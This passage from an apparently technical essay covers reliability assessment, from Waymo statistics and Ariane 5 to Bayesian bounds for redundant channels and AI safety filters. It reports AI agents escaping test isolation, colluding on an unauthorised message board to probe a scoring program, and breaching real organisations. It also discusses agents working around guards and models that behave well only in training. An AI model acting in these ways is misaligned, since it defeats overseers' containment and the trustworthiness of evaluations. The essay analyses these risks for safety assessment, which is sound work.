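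$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^i}{i!}=0.05.$$

The table applies this to Waymo's June total. It treats each fatal crash as one death.

| Fatal crashes counted | Upper limit per 100 million miles, 95% confidence | Miles needed to match the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Counting one fatal crash moves the date from July 2026 to about spring 2027 at the current pace. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's figures come from surface streets in five metropolitan areas. The national rate also counts each death once even when two vehicles were involved, which makes the target slightly too strict for Waymo.

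Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, so the company groups them with serious-injury crashes. The evidence for this combined category is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, a 95% reduction. These figures imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

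Some of Waymo's advantage may come from the comparison. Police records miss some human crashes, and Waymo has to estimate how dangerous its streets are. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, still found a large advantage. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Clubic reports that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

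The record supports a claim that Waymo cars cause or suffer fewer injuries than human drivers do on these streets, but it does not show ultra-high reliability. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours, so even a record without a death would only bound the death rate at $2.8\times10^{-7}$ per hour, which is about the rate for human drivers at that speed. Supporting a claim of $10^{-9}$ per hour would take 75 billion miles, or about 375 years at Waymo's current pace.

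### Software updates and shared failures in a fleet

The total also combines miles driven by different releases of the software. If an assessor treats the system as new after each update, as Littlewood recommends for repaired programs, most of the old miles no longer count. With a new release every quarter, each release would drive about 50 million miles. If no one died in those miles, they would support an upper limit on the death rate of six per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate.

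The older miles are still some evidence about the current program, because most updates leave much of it unchanged and developers usually make them to improve it. But pooling old and new miles assumes that no update has introduced a serious new fault and that repairs work.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why an assessor should check the second assumption. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* recounts that robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo said it had fully deployed corrective software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so an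 injury rate could look excellent while the cars kept making a mistake that might eventually kill a child.

Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, criticizes company safety dashboards because combined figures can make unusual cases seem less important, Infobae reports. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

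Expansion also changes the operational profile. Waymo leaves freeways out of its human benchmark, and in May 2026 it paused its freeway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites. Another hundred million miles on city streets would provide very little evidence about that problem.

Cars running the same software can also fail at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the traffic lights went dark and groups of Waymo cars stopped at intersections. Thubron explains in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that the cars were treating the intersections as four-way stops, the standard procedure when signals fail. This rule sounds sensible for one intersection, but many cars following it at once blocked the streets.

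For such events, each power failure is closer to a single test of a city's thousand cars than to a thousand independent tests. The bound from millions of miles assumes that failures occur independently, so it can greatly overstate the evidence that the fleet can handle city-wide emergencies.

### A backup with the same program

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because its backup inertial reference system shared a fault with the main one. These systems measure a rocket's position and motion. The two units had identical hardware and software, with one in control and the other ready to take over.

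*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of an inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traces the loss of the rocket to a routine inherited from Ariane 4. The routine converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number no longer fitted. The backup inertial reference unit shut down first. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. As a result, the engine nozzles swung over, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

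The routine served no purpose after lift-off in Ariane 5. The unit's designers had made it shut down when it detected an error, because they expected errors to come from random hardware faults, and a healthy backup could then take over. But both units ran the same program on nearly the same measurements, so the condition that stopped one was bound to stop the other.

Multiplying the two units' hardware failure probabilities would have given a tiny probability that both would fail, but the software fault made a double failure almost certain on Ariane 5's intended trajectory.

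The inquiry found that the specification for the reference system did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. A second team working from the same document could have assumed the same range of speeds, so two separately written programs might both have failed. Years of successful service on Ariane 4 had not exposed the fault, because they included no flight with Ariane 5's speeds.

Hardware failures can share a cause too, even when engineers have thought about keeping components separate. Downer points out that birds tend to fly in flocks, so when a bird hits one engine, the other engine is more likely to be hit too. He also notes that the safety assessments for the Fukushima nuclear plant had wrongly treated its backup generators as independent.

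### AI agents that broke out of tests

For AI agents, the public evidence from 2026 consists of incidents rather than recorded hours of operation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Earlier in July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and leaderboards, during a security test.

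METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

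Those 700 agents did not fail independently, since they faced the same test and could influence one another through the message board. If each of the 1,200 had a 1% chance of joining, regardless of what the others did, about twelve would have joined. A majority vote may not protect against such failures, because here the agents that joined outnumbered those that didn't.

The shared cause in Anthropic's cases is the faulty test setup, which gave the models access to real systems. The models also came from one developer and probably had much of their training in common, but it isn't clear from the incidents how much that contributed. The link between the two companies' cases is even weaker. In both, models reached real targets from a security test, but that similarity in circumstances doesn't establish that the companies' models share a weakness or would fail on the same input.

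None of these incidents gives a joint failure rate. Calculating one would require the number of comparable tests, including those in which every agent stayed within its limits. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is not a reliable estimate of the probability that an agent joins an attack, because the agents were in contact and the group amounts to little more than one observation. The incidents show that AI agents can fail together in large numbers, but not whether this happens in one such test in ten or one in ten thousand.

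## Adding proof, design arguments and prior belief to tests

Before a system enters service, an assessor may also have evidence besides tests, such as a proof about the code, a very simple design, or experience with similar products. Such evidence is hard to include in a reliability calculation. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to do this for redundant pairs in which one component is so simple that it might have no faults.

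### A component that may never fail

The idea grew out of Littlewood's work on the assessment of Sizewell B. Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary protection system's software was free of faults, but the hardwired secondary system does much less, so its designers might well have got it completely right.

Littlewood and Rushby call the components of a one-of-two system channels. Channel A is complex, and the assessor estimates its probability of failure on demand, $p_A$. Channel B is *possibly perfect*. A perfect channel never fails dangerously, however long it is used. It may still depart from its detailed requirements in harmless ways, so Littlewood and Rushby call it perfect rather than correct. The probability that B is imperfect is $q_B$.

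The system fails only when both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \times q_B.$$

Suppose A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The bound is then $10^{-4}\times10^{-2}=10^{-6}$. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect, in which case the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, the calculation assumes that it fails whenever A does, so the pair is only as reliable as A alone.

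This bound looks like the product rule, but it doesn't need the unsafe assumption that A and B fail independently. Whether A fails depends on the input, while B's imperfection is a property of the whole program, fixed before any input arrives. If $p_A$ is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next input. Learning that B had failed on that input would change it, because it would suggest that the input is a hard one. The bound allows for hard inputs by assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

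This simple bound takes no account of how reliable B is if B is imperfect. If engineers know of a fault in B that shows up once in a million demands, $q_B$ is 1 and the bound is $p_A$. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) and *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) relax the requirement to "quasi-perfection", which allows B a tiny probability of failure. If quasi-perfection means a failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and $q_B$ is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the pair fails with probability at most $p_Aq_B+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, the bound in the example rises only from $10^{-6}$ to $1.1\times10^{-6}$.

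### Doubts that affect both channels

In practice nobody knows $p_A$ or $q_B$ exactly. The assessor has beliefs about both, and has to average the bound over them:

$$E[p_A\,q_B]=E[p_A]\,E[q_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(p_A,q_B).$$

Littlewood and Miller's model of diverse programs has the same form, but the covariance in that model comes from inputs that are hard for both programs rather than from the assessor's beliefs about A and B. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so trust B less as well.

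A small chance of such a misunderstanding can dominate the result. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance of it, in which case A would fail on one demand in 200 and B would have a 50% chance of being imperfect. Suppose also that $p_A$ is otherwise $5\times10^{-5}$ and $q_B$ is $5\times10^{-3}$. The averages are still about $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$, and their product is still about $10^{-6}$. But the average of the product $p_A q_B$ is about $2.5\times10^{-5}$, which is 25 times higher.

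Littlewood and Rushby argue that shared doubts of this kind are the only sound reason for the two beliefs to depend on each other. If A does badly on one class of inputs, that is evidence about A. A machine-checked proof about B covers all inputs alike, so A's bad patch shouldn't weaken it. They therefore take the shared doubts out and represent them by one number, $C$, the assessor's probability that something common to both channels has gone wrong. They assume that in that case the system is certain to fail. The bound becomes

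$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C+(1-C)\,P_A\,Q_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $Q_B$ are the assessor's average values for the two channels when there is no such common fault.

Littlewood and Rushby think $10^{-7}$ could be plausible for common faults alone, since the channels share very little. But they suggest $10^{-5}$ so that $C$ can also account for any remaining dependence between the beliefs, and the table uses that value. The top row is their example, and the third comes from a textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*.

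| A's failure probability | Probability that B is imperfect | Product | Bound with $C=10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ |

The product falls by a factor of a thousand from the top row to the bottom, but the bound falls only by half. Littlewood and Rushby suggest two interpretations. One is that claims of ultra-high reliability may deserve suspicion whenever they need a tiny probability of common faults. The other is that $C$ may be too crude, because it mixes real common faults, which may be very unlikely, with dependence between beliefs.

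They also describe a later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that avoids $C$. An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% confident that $q_B$ is below $10^{-4}$ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$, the product of the two bounds. The combined doubt is at most 15%, the sum of the separate doubts of 5% and 10%, however the beliefs depend on each other. This is because the chance that at least one of two statements is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. But somebody still has to deal with the 15% doubt, and the method doesn't indicate how bad the system might be if either bound is wrong.

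### Taking the worst prior that fits a few beliefs

A Bayesian calculation normally requires the assessor to say how likely every possible failure probability is. Experts can rarely do that, and may be willing to say only that they are 90% confident the failure probability is below $10^{-4}$. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses whichever prior distribution gives the worst result among all those consistent with the assessor's statement.

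In 2011 Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked this out for a single statement. The assessor has confidence $1-x$ that the failure probability is at most $y$. In the worst case, it is exactly $y$ if the assessor is right, and the system fails on every demand if the assessor is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

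$$y(1-x)+x = x+y-xy.$$

For 90% confidence in $10^{-4}$, this comes to about 0.1, almost all of it from the remaining 10% doubt. To get down to $10^{-3}$, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in $10^{-4}$. For the 85% confidence in $10^{-8}$ from Littlewood and Povyakalo's method, the same formula gives a failure probability of up to 0.15.

A short test helps a great deal, because a system that always fails can't pass even one demand. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most $5\times10^{-4}$. The worst-case expected failure probability is 0.010495 before testing and 0.000573 after 50 demands without a failure. After the test, the worst case puts the remaining 1% of belief at about one failure in fifty demands, a rate high enough to matter but low enough that the system has a fair chance of passing.

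But no amount of further testing takes the figure below $5\times10^{-4}$. The assessor didn't say how the belief is spread below that value, so in the worst prior none of it lies there. Bishop and colleagues suggest asking the assessor instead whether the program might have no faults. They think experts would find it easier to defend "they may have got it completely right" than a claim that a program too complex to be fault-free fails extremely rarely.

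Their formula for this case is too optimistic after a long test because it keeps the belief in a faulty but acceptable program at the stated limit $y$. If the same assessor has a 10% prior belief that there are no faults, the formula gives $2.9\times10^{-5}$ after 10,000 clean demands. If the remaining 89% lies at $2\times10^{-4}$ instead of at the limit, which is consistent with everything the assessor said, the result is $1.1\times10^{-4}$, nearly four times as high. After a long clean run, the faults that raise the result most are those that cause failures rarely enough to have escaped the test.

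The corrected calculation is short. Let $q$ be the prior probability that the program has a fault, and say nothing about how often a faulty program fails. The worst prior puts all of $q$ at one failure probability $p$, and after $n$ clean demands the probability of failure on the next is

$$\max_p \frac{q\,p(1-p)^n}{1-q+q(1-p)^n}\approx\frac{q}{2.7\,n}\quad\text{for small } q.$$

The table shows how many clean demands an assessor needs before this worst case drops to a given target.

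| Prior probability of a fault | Clean demands for $10^{-4}$ | Clean demands for $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 50% | 2,800 | 280 million |
| 10% | 390 | 39 million |
| 1% | 37 | 3.7 million |

The amount of testing needed is roughly proportional to the assessor's probability that the program has a fault. A proof that justifies cutting that probability from 10% to 1% therefore saves about nine tenths of the testing. Modest targets then need very little testing, but for a target of $10^{-9}$, even an assessor who is 99% sure the program is faultless still needs millions of demands without a failure, or millions of hours if the target is an hourly rate.

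*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* also uses such a belief to estimate the chance that a system will never fail in its lifetime. A program that is faultless with probability 0.9 has at least a 90% chance of handling any number of demands without failing. By contrast, an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run without failure gives it only a 50% chance of running for the same length again without failing.

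The possibility of perfection also explains an odd result from Salako and Zhao, in which an assessor who is unsure that the tests are independent loses confidence when a failure-free test goes on for too long. If every program has some fault, even a very good one must eventually fail in independent tests. After a very long run without failures, the most likely explanation is then that the test outcomes were linked and the program is bad. But a faultless program would also never fail. If the assessor allows a 10% chance of no faults and a 5% chance of a bad program with linked outcomes, confidence settles at no less than about two in three instead of falling to zero. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in the same direction.

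Only positive correlation reduces confidence in this way. Outcomes are negatively correlated if a failure tends to be followed by successes, as may happen when testers alternate stressful and easy demands. In Salako and Zhao's examples, allowing for possible negative correlation had no visible effect on confidence after a run without failures, because a system whose outcomes alternate in this way would have failed early in the run.

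### Common-cause factors

Engineers usually handle dependence between redundant hardware units with less theory. They assume that a fixed fraction of each unit's failures, the *common-cause factor* or beta factor, comes from causes that strike all the units at once. If each of two units fails with probability $p$ and the factor is $\beta$, then

$$p_{AB}=\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2\approx\beta p.$$

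For $p=10^{-4}$ and $\beta=5\%$, the pair fails with a probability of $5\times10^{-6}$, compared with $10^{-8}$ under the product rule. When failures are rare, $\beta$ approximately equals the failure correlation phi. Adding a third or fourth unit cannot bring the calculated failure probability below $\beta p$.

For hardware, the values come partly from experience. Nuclear analysts estimate the fraction from their records of pumps, valves and generators that failed together. For systems without such records, the industrial standard IEC 61508 has a checklist that is explicitly for hardware. Engineers score a design for separation, diversity, testing, staff training and similar features, and the score gives a factor between about 0.5% and 10%.

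It's hard to see how the same numbers could describe design faults. Two identical programs share all of their faults, so their factor is 100% however far apart their cabinets are. For separately written programs, the factor depends on which two a project gets. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one pair would need a factor of 100% and another 0.2%, though a checklist that scores the development process would have given both pairs much the same value.

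The shared fraction also rises as developers remove faults that only one version has. Multiplying the new, lower failure rate by the old fraction then wrongly implies that the pair has become more reliable.

### The limits that regulators set

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, deals with the uncertainty by limiting the reliability that plant operators may claim. Under the December 2023 edition of its guide to computer-based safety systems, an operator without a robust justification may claim only that such a system fails on no more than about three demands in ten.

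To claim more, the operator has to show that the developers followed good practice throughout and that a separate team has examined the finished product, preferably by different methods. If that team finds many faults, the operator has to correct them, review the whole production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. Even with all this, the lowest failure probability the operator can claim for a single system is $10^{-4}$ per demand, though ONR allows for a lower figure if software engineering improves.

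ONR also limits the credit an operator can claim by multiplying the contributions of several minor computer systems, each of which makes an accident a little less likely. It caps the total claim for such systems in one accident sequence at about one in ten, because a common software fault could defeat several of them. Where a plant needs diverse systems for its most important safety functions and one of them is computer-based, ONR expects one of the others to work without a computer. If an operator claims very high reliability from diverse software, ONR reduces the claim unless every aspect of the design and production is dissimilar.

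Littlewood and Rushby cite a recommended limit of $10^{-5}$ for common-cause failures in British nuclear practice. Under the product rule, two systems that each reach $10^{-4}$ would together reach $10^{-8}$, but the limit holds the pair at $10^{-5}$, as a common-cause factor of 10% would. The limit is a convention about how far to trust an argument, not a measured rate of shared faults.

Littlewood and Rushby apply the limit to each demand, while the textbook chapter on their method gives it per operating hour. For a reactor that needs its protection system once a year, $10^{-5}$ per demand is about $10^{-9}$ per hour, so the two versions differ by a factor of nearly 9,000. ONR has put out a new edition of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) for consultation, so the rules behind these limits may change.

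American practice has been stricter in one respect. NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, wrote in NEI 20-07 that the national regulator had approved only two ways of ruling out a common software failure. A plant could install diverse equipment or do testing so extensive that only simple devices could qualify. NEI proposed an alternative because neither method suits a complex digital system.

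### Monitors for systems that can't stop

Unlike a reactor, an aircraft in flight can't just shut down. For systems that have to keep running, Littlewood and Rushby replace the second channel with a monitor. Channel A does the work, and channel B only checks whether A is violating a safety requirement. If it is, B raises an alarm, other equipment ignores A's output, and another subsystem or the crew takes over.

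Suppose A violates the requirement $f_A$ times per hour, and $M$ is the hourly rate of failures caused by parts that both channels share, such as sensors. The rate of undetected violations is then at most

$$M+f_A\,q_B.$$

This can reach the aviation figure with tests of feasible length. If $f_A$ is $10^{-5}$ per hour and $q_B$ is $10^{-4}$, their product is $10^{-9}$ per hour. Bounding $f_A$ at $10^{-5}$ takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, or about four months with a hundred copies running at once. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines already allow a similar design, in which a function that needs the strictest development level, A, consists of a main channel developed to level C and a monitor developed to level A.

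In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood apply the idea to control software that must meet deadlines. Channel A has all the functions, and engineers estimate its running times by measuring them. Channel B contains only the critical code, runs it in a fixed and simple pattern, and relies on a calculated upper limit for every running time. Burns and Littlewood argue that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels should be independent too, because measurement and calculation are different kinds of evidence. Their argument depends partly on assuming that the deadlines are right. If somebody set a deadline too late for stable flight, both channels could meet it and the aircraft could still crash.

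Monitors have failed in this way. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The system had put the healthier of its two fuel computers in charge, but one of that computer's faults kept its commands from reaching the pumps. Another device measured the fuel level independently, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The mistake was in the rule for deciding which computers were healthy, and a proof that every unit obeyed its specification would not have revealed it.

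On American Airlines Flight 903, in May 1997, a monitor worked as designed and made an emergency worse. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

A monitor therefore needs evidence against false alarms as well as missed ones. Where a false alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby say that the probability of an imperfection that could cause one may have to be as low as $10^{-6}$. Testing can ease this requirement by showing that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm. For the A340, they recommend monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks. This would have given an early warning and, at worst, sent the crew to a troubleshooting procedure.

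### How anyone could know the probability of perfection

The argument now depends on $q_B$. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ credible for a well-verified channel, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. Zhao points out that $q_B$ can mean either the fraction of faulty programs among all those that a given process would produce for the task, or an assessor's confidence in one particular program.

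The fraction of imperfect programs can be measured in principle, but the $3/n$ bound also applies to it. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one program in a hundred is imperfect, an assessor would need 300 programs from the same process, all of them perfect. For $10^{-4}$, the assessor would need 30,000. The assessor would also have to know that each program was perfect, and a test with no failures can't establish that.

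In practice, $q_B$ is a judgement, but a better one to rely on than a judgement that two complex programs fail independently. An assessor has to defend a moderate number about one small program, and reviewers can inspect the code and the proof. I would be surprised if many reviewers objected to $q_B=10^{-2}$ for a well-verified channel of a few hundred lines.

 At $10^{-4}$ the judgement is much harder to defend, and the monitor that reached $10^{-9}$ per hour needed exactly that value.

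A proof supports the judgement only as far as its specification and its model of the machine are right. Burns and Littlewood's calculated running times depend on the processor's manual, which may give the wrong delay for an instruction. The textbook chapter adds that the proof tool may be unsound and the specification wrong or incomplete. A single failure in the final tests also overturns the judgement. Littlewood and Rushby then require the entire channel to be replaced, because a repaired program is no longer one that its developers got right the first time.

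### Neural networks and simple guards

A large neural network can serve as channel A, which needs only an estimated failure probability, but not as channel B. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so there is no specification to prove the network against. There is also little reason to believe a model is perfect when it has already made mistakes in tests. If both channels are large networks, $q_B$ is 1 and the bound reduces to $p_A$, so adding the second network doesn't improve the bound.

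A second network may still help, but showing that it does requires counting joint failures. Common-cause factors from hardware can't replace that count. When Bhardwaj and colleagues paired agents running models from different vendors, the failure correlation was 0.82, far above the hardware checklist's maximum of 10%. Those agents failed on more than a third of their missions, so the 0.82 figure may not hold for rare failures.

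Conservative Bayesian inference works for a network, but it offers less benefit because an assessor can't honestly assign a nonzero probability to the network having no faults. The assessor can still state a belief about the network's failure probability and update it with tests. The methods also have to allow for failures during the test, which Salako and Zhao leave to future work on machine learning.

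The argument regains most of its strength when one channel is a small guard written in ordinary code. For example, an AI agent that handles refunds might get one request in a hundred wrong, and in a tenth of those cases try to pay more than the company's limit. A few lines of code block any payment above the limit, and an assessor puts the chance that this code is imperfect at one in a thousand. The chance that a request leads to a payment above the limit is then at most one in a million.

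This holds even if the agent looks for ways around the guard, because the bound already assumes that an imperfect guard fails every time the agent oversteps. But the agent must not be able to change the guard or the figures the guard reads, and the assessor also has to consider whether the agent oversteps more often in use than it did in testing. People can also make mistakes in the guard. When Anthropic's models entered real companies' systems, the guard was supposed to be the isolation around the test, which somebody had misconfigured.

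The guard also checks only what its developers could state exactly. The agent's other wrong refunds, nine in every thousand requests, are all within the limit, so even a flawless guard lets them all through.

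## What can be claimed for several AI models together

Nobody can write a fixed rule that catches every dangerous request people send to a chatbot, so a developer may have AI models check the requests. Suppose a company passes each request to three models from different suppliers and refuses it if any of them flags it. In tests, each model misses one dangerous request in 1,000. The company multiplies the three figures and claims that only one dangerous request in a billion gets past all three.

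### One miss in a billion

By the $3/n$ bound, directly showing a joint miss rate of at most $10^{-9}$ takes about three billion dangerous requests without a joint miss. A test on a million labelled dangerous requests with no joint misses supports a bound of only $3\times10^{-6}$, which is 3,000 times higher than the claimed rate. The rest of the claim depends on assuming that the models miss requests independently.

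Suppose instead that all the misses fall on 1% of dangerous requests, perhaps those written in code or spread over several messages. Each model misses one in ten of these, so its overall miss rate is still one in 1,000. But the probability that all three miss the same request is

$$0.01\times0.1^3=10^{-5},$$

which is ten thousand times the claimed figure.

In every row of the table, each model misses one dangerous request in 1,000. The last column is calculated for a service that receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day.

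| Share of dangerous requests that are hard | Each model's miss rate on those | All three miss | Joint misses expected in a million tests | Average time between joint misses in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.001 | 274 years |
| 10% | 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 2.7 years |
| 1% | 0.1 | $10^{-5}$ | 10 | 10 days |
| 0.1% | 1 | $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 2.4 hours |

If 1% of the requests were hard, a million labelled tests would almost certainly expose the problem. If 10% were hard, there would be a 90% chance that the tests included no request that all three models missed, although the true rate of such misses would be a hundred times the claimed rate. The tester could still find that the product rule was wrong by counting the requests that two models both missed, because any two would miss about ten together, compared with one if their failures were independent. Neither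 count would reveal a shared weakness on a kind of request too rare to appear in the tests.

If 1% of requests are hard, the three models together miss a hundredth as many as one model alone. That is a good reason for the company to use the extra models, but it does not justify claiming the further ten-thousand-fold reduction.

Using three models also increases false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, the three together may flag up to 3%, or 30 million a day in a service with a billion requests. The company may therefore refuse a request only when at least two models flag it. The system then fails when any two models miss a harmful request. The probability of this is $3\times10^{-6}$ under the product rule, but $2.8\times10^{-4}$ if 1% of requests are hard.

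The program that collects the verdicts can fail too. Tunctürk and colleagues include this in their calculation for a vote among three models:

$$P_{\text{sys}}=v+(1-v)\,P(\text{too many models fail}),$$

where $v$ is the probability that the voting program itself fails. If it wrongly lets one dangerous request in a million through, no set of models can bring the system down to one in a billion. In their test on chemical hazards, the only wrong vote came after a call to one model had failed. The program went on with the other two, and one of them left out a hazard statement.

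### Billions of requests and few labels

A flight-control program accumulates operating experience only as fast as aircraft log flight hours. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that widely used language models process billions of queries a day. Testers can also save real requests and rerun them. For a model that only reads text, the saved request is the whole input, so the test needs no simulator. Testing an agent that acts on its surroundings still requires one, because the agent's actions affect its later inputs.

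But testers have to know which requests were dangerous. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is dangerous. A year of traffic contains about 3.7 million dangerous requests. If testers found them all and no joint miss had occurred, they could claim a joint miss rate of at most about $8\times10^{-7}$. To find them all, they would have to read every request, and at a minute per request, one day's traffic would take more than 8,000 working years.

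The models' own alarms can't replace this reading. For any dangerous request, each of the three models either raises an alarm or doesn't, which gives eight possible patterns. After reviewers have checked the alarms, the company knows how often seven of the patterns occur. In the eighth, no model raises an alarm, so the alarms don't distinguish the request from a harmless one. The record of confirmed alarms would be the same whether there were a thousand such requests or none. Estimating their number from the other seven counts requires an assumption about how the models' misses depend on one another, which is the point in dispute.

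Testers can instead generate requests whose labels they know in advance. Jones and colleagues used a model without the usual refusal training to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. At a hypothetical price of a hundredth of a cent per check, running three billion such queries through three models would cost about $900,000. A test of the required size may therefore be affordable, which it never was for flight control.

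But wrong labels would cause the same trouble as faulty answer keys in benchmarks. If 1% of the written requests were actually harmless, reviewers would have to find the few real misses among up to 30 million false ones. The test would also include only the kinds of requests the writing model tends to produce. If that model learned from much the same text as the three checkers, it may never write the dangerous requests that they fail to recognise.

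### Attackers, test recognition and new versions

The results of failure-free testing apply only if the test inputs come from the operational profile, and attackers change that profile on purpose. Suppose an attacker discovers which 1% of dangerous requests are hard and sends only those. Each attempt then gets past all three models with a probability of $10^{-3}$ instead of $10^{-5}$, and a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. This could happen even if the original test was perfectly accurate for ordinary users. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts also leave out attackers who adapt to the model.

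Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. This can happen simply because their training included many requests in the style of published safety tests. If the models catch all such requests, and 90% of a million test requests are in that style, only the other 100,000 test how they handle anything else. All three models may have learned the same style, so their joint record can look clean for this reason alone.

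In a more worrying case, called *deceptive alignment*, a model detects whether it is in training or in real use and behaves well only in training. For this case, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every input the model could receive in use at least a tiny probability, and then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. This requires estimating probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

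Suppliers often replace their models within months, so the system under test rarely stays the same for long. If each of three suppliers replaces its model every six months, the combination changes every two months on average. After each change, test results for the other two models remain valid, but any joint result that includes the replaced model no longer applies. To repeat the full demonstration in two months, testers would need about 50 million labelled dangerous requests a day. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend rerunning their assessment whenever a model version, a prompt or the mix of uses changes. In their own test, they accessed two of the models by general names rather than dated versions, so a later run under the same names might test different models.

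Finally, the tests have to be independent. A million requests made by rewording 500 originals may provide little more evidence than the 500 would.

### Making rare outputs common

Some methods estimate the probability of a rare failure without waiting for it to occur by chance. Wu and Hilton tried four of them on language models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than commercial ones. They drew random strings of tokens (words and word fragments) from eight distributions as inputs, and treated it as a failure when the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next.

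Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to measure the true probabilities. They then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would almost always produce no failures in so few runs.

Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ in which failures are common and corrects for the change:

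$$P(\text{failure})=E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ causes a failure}]\right],$$

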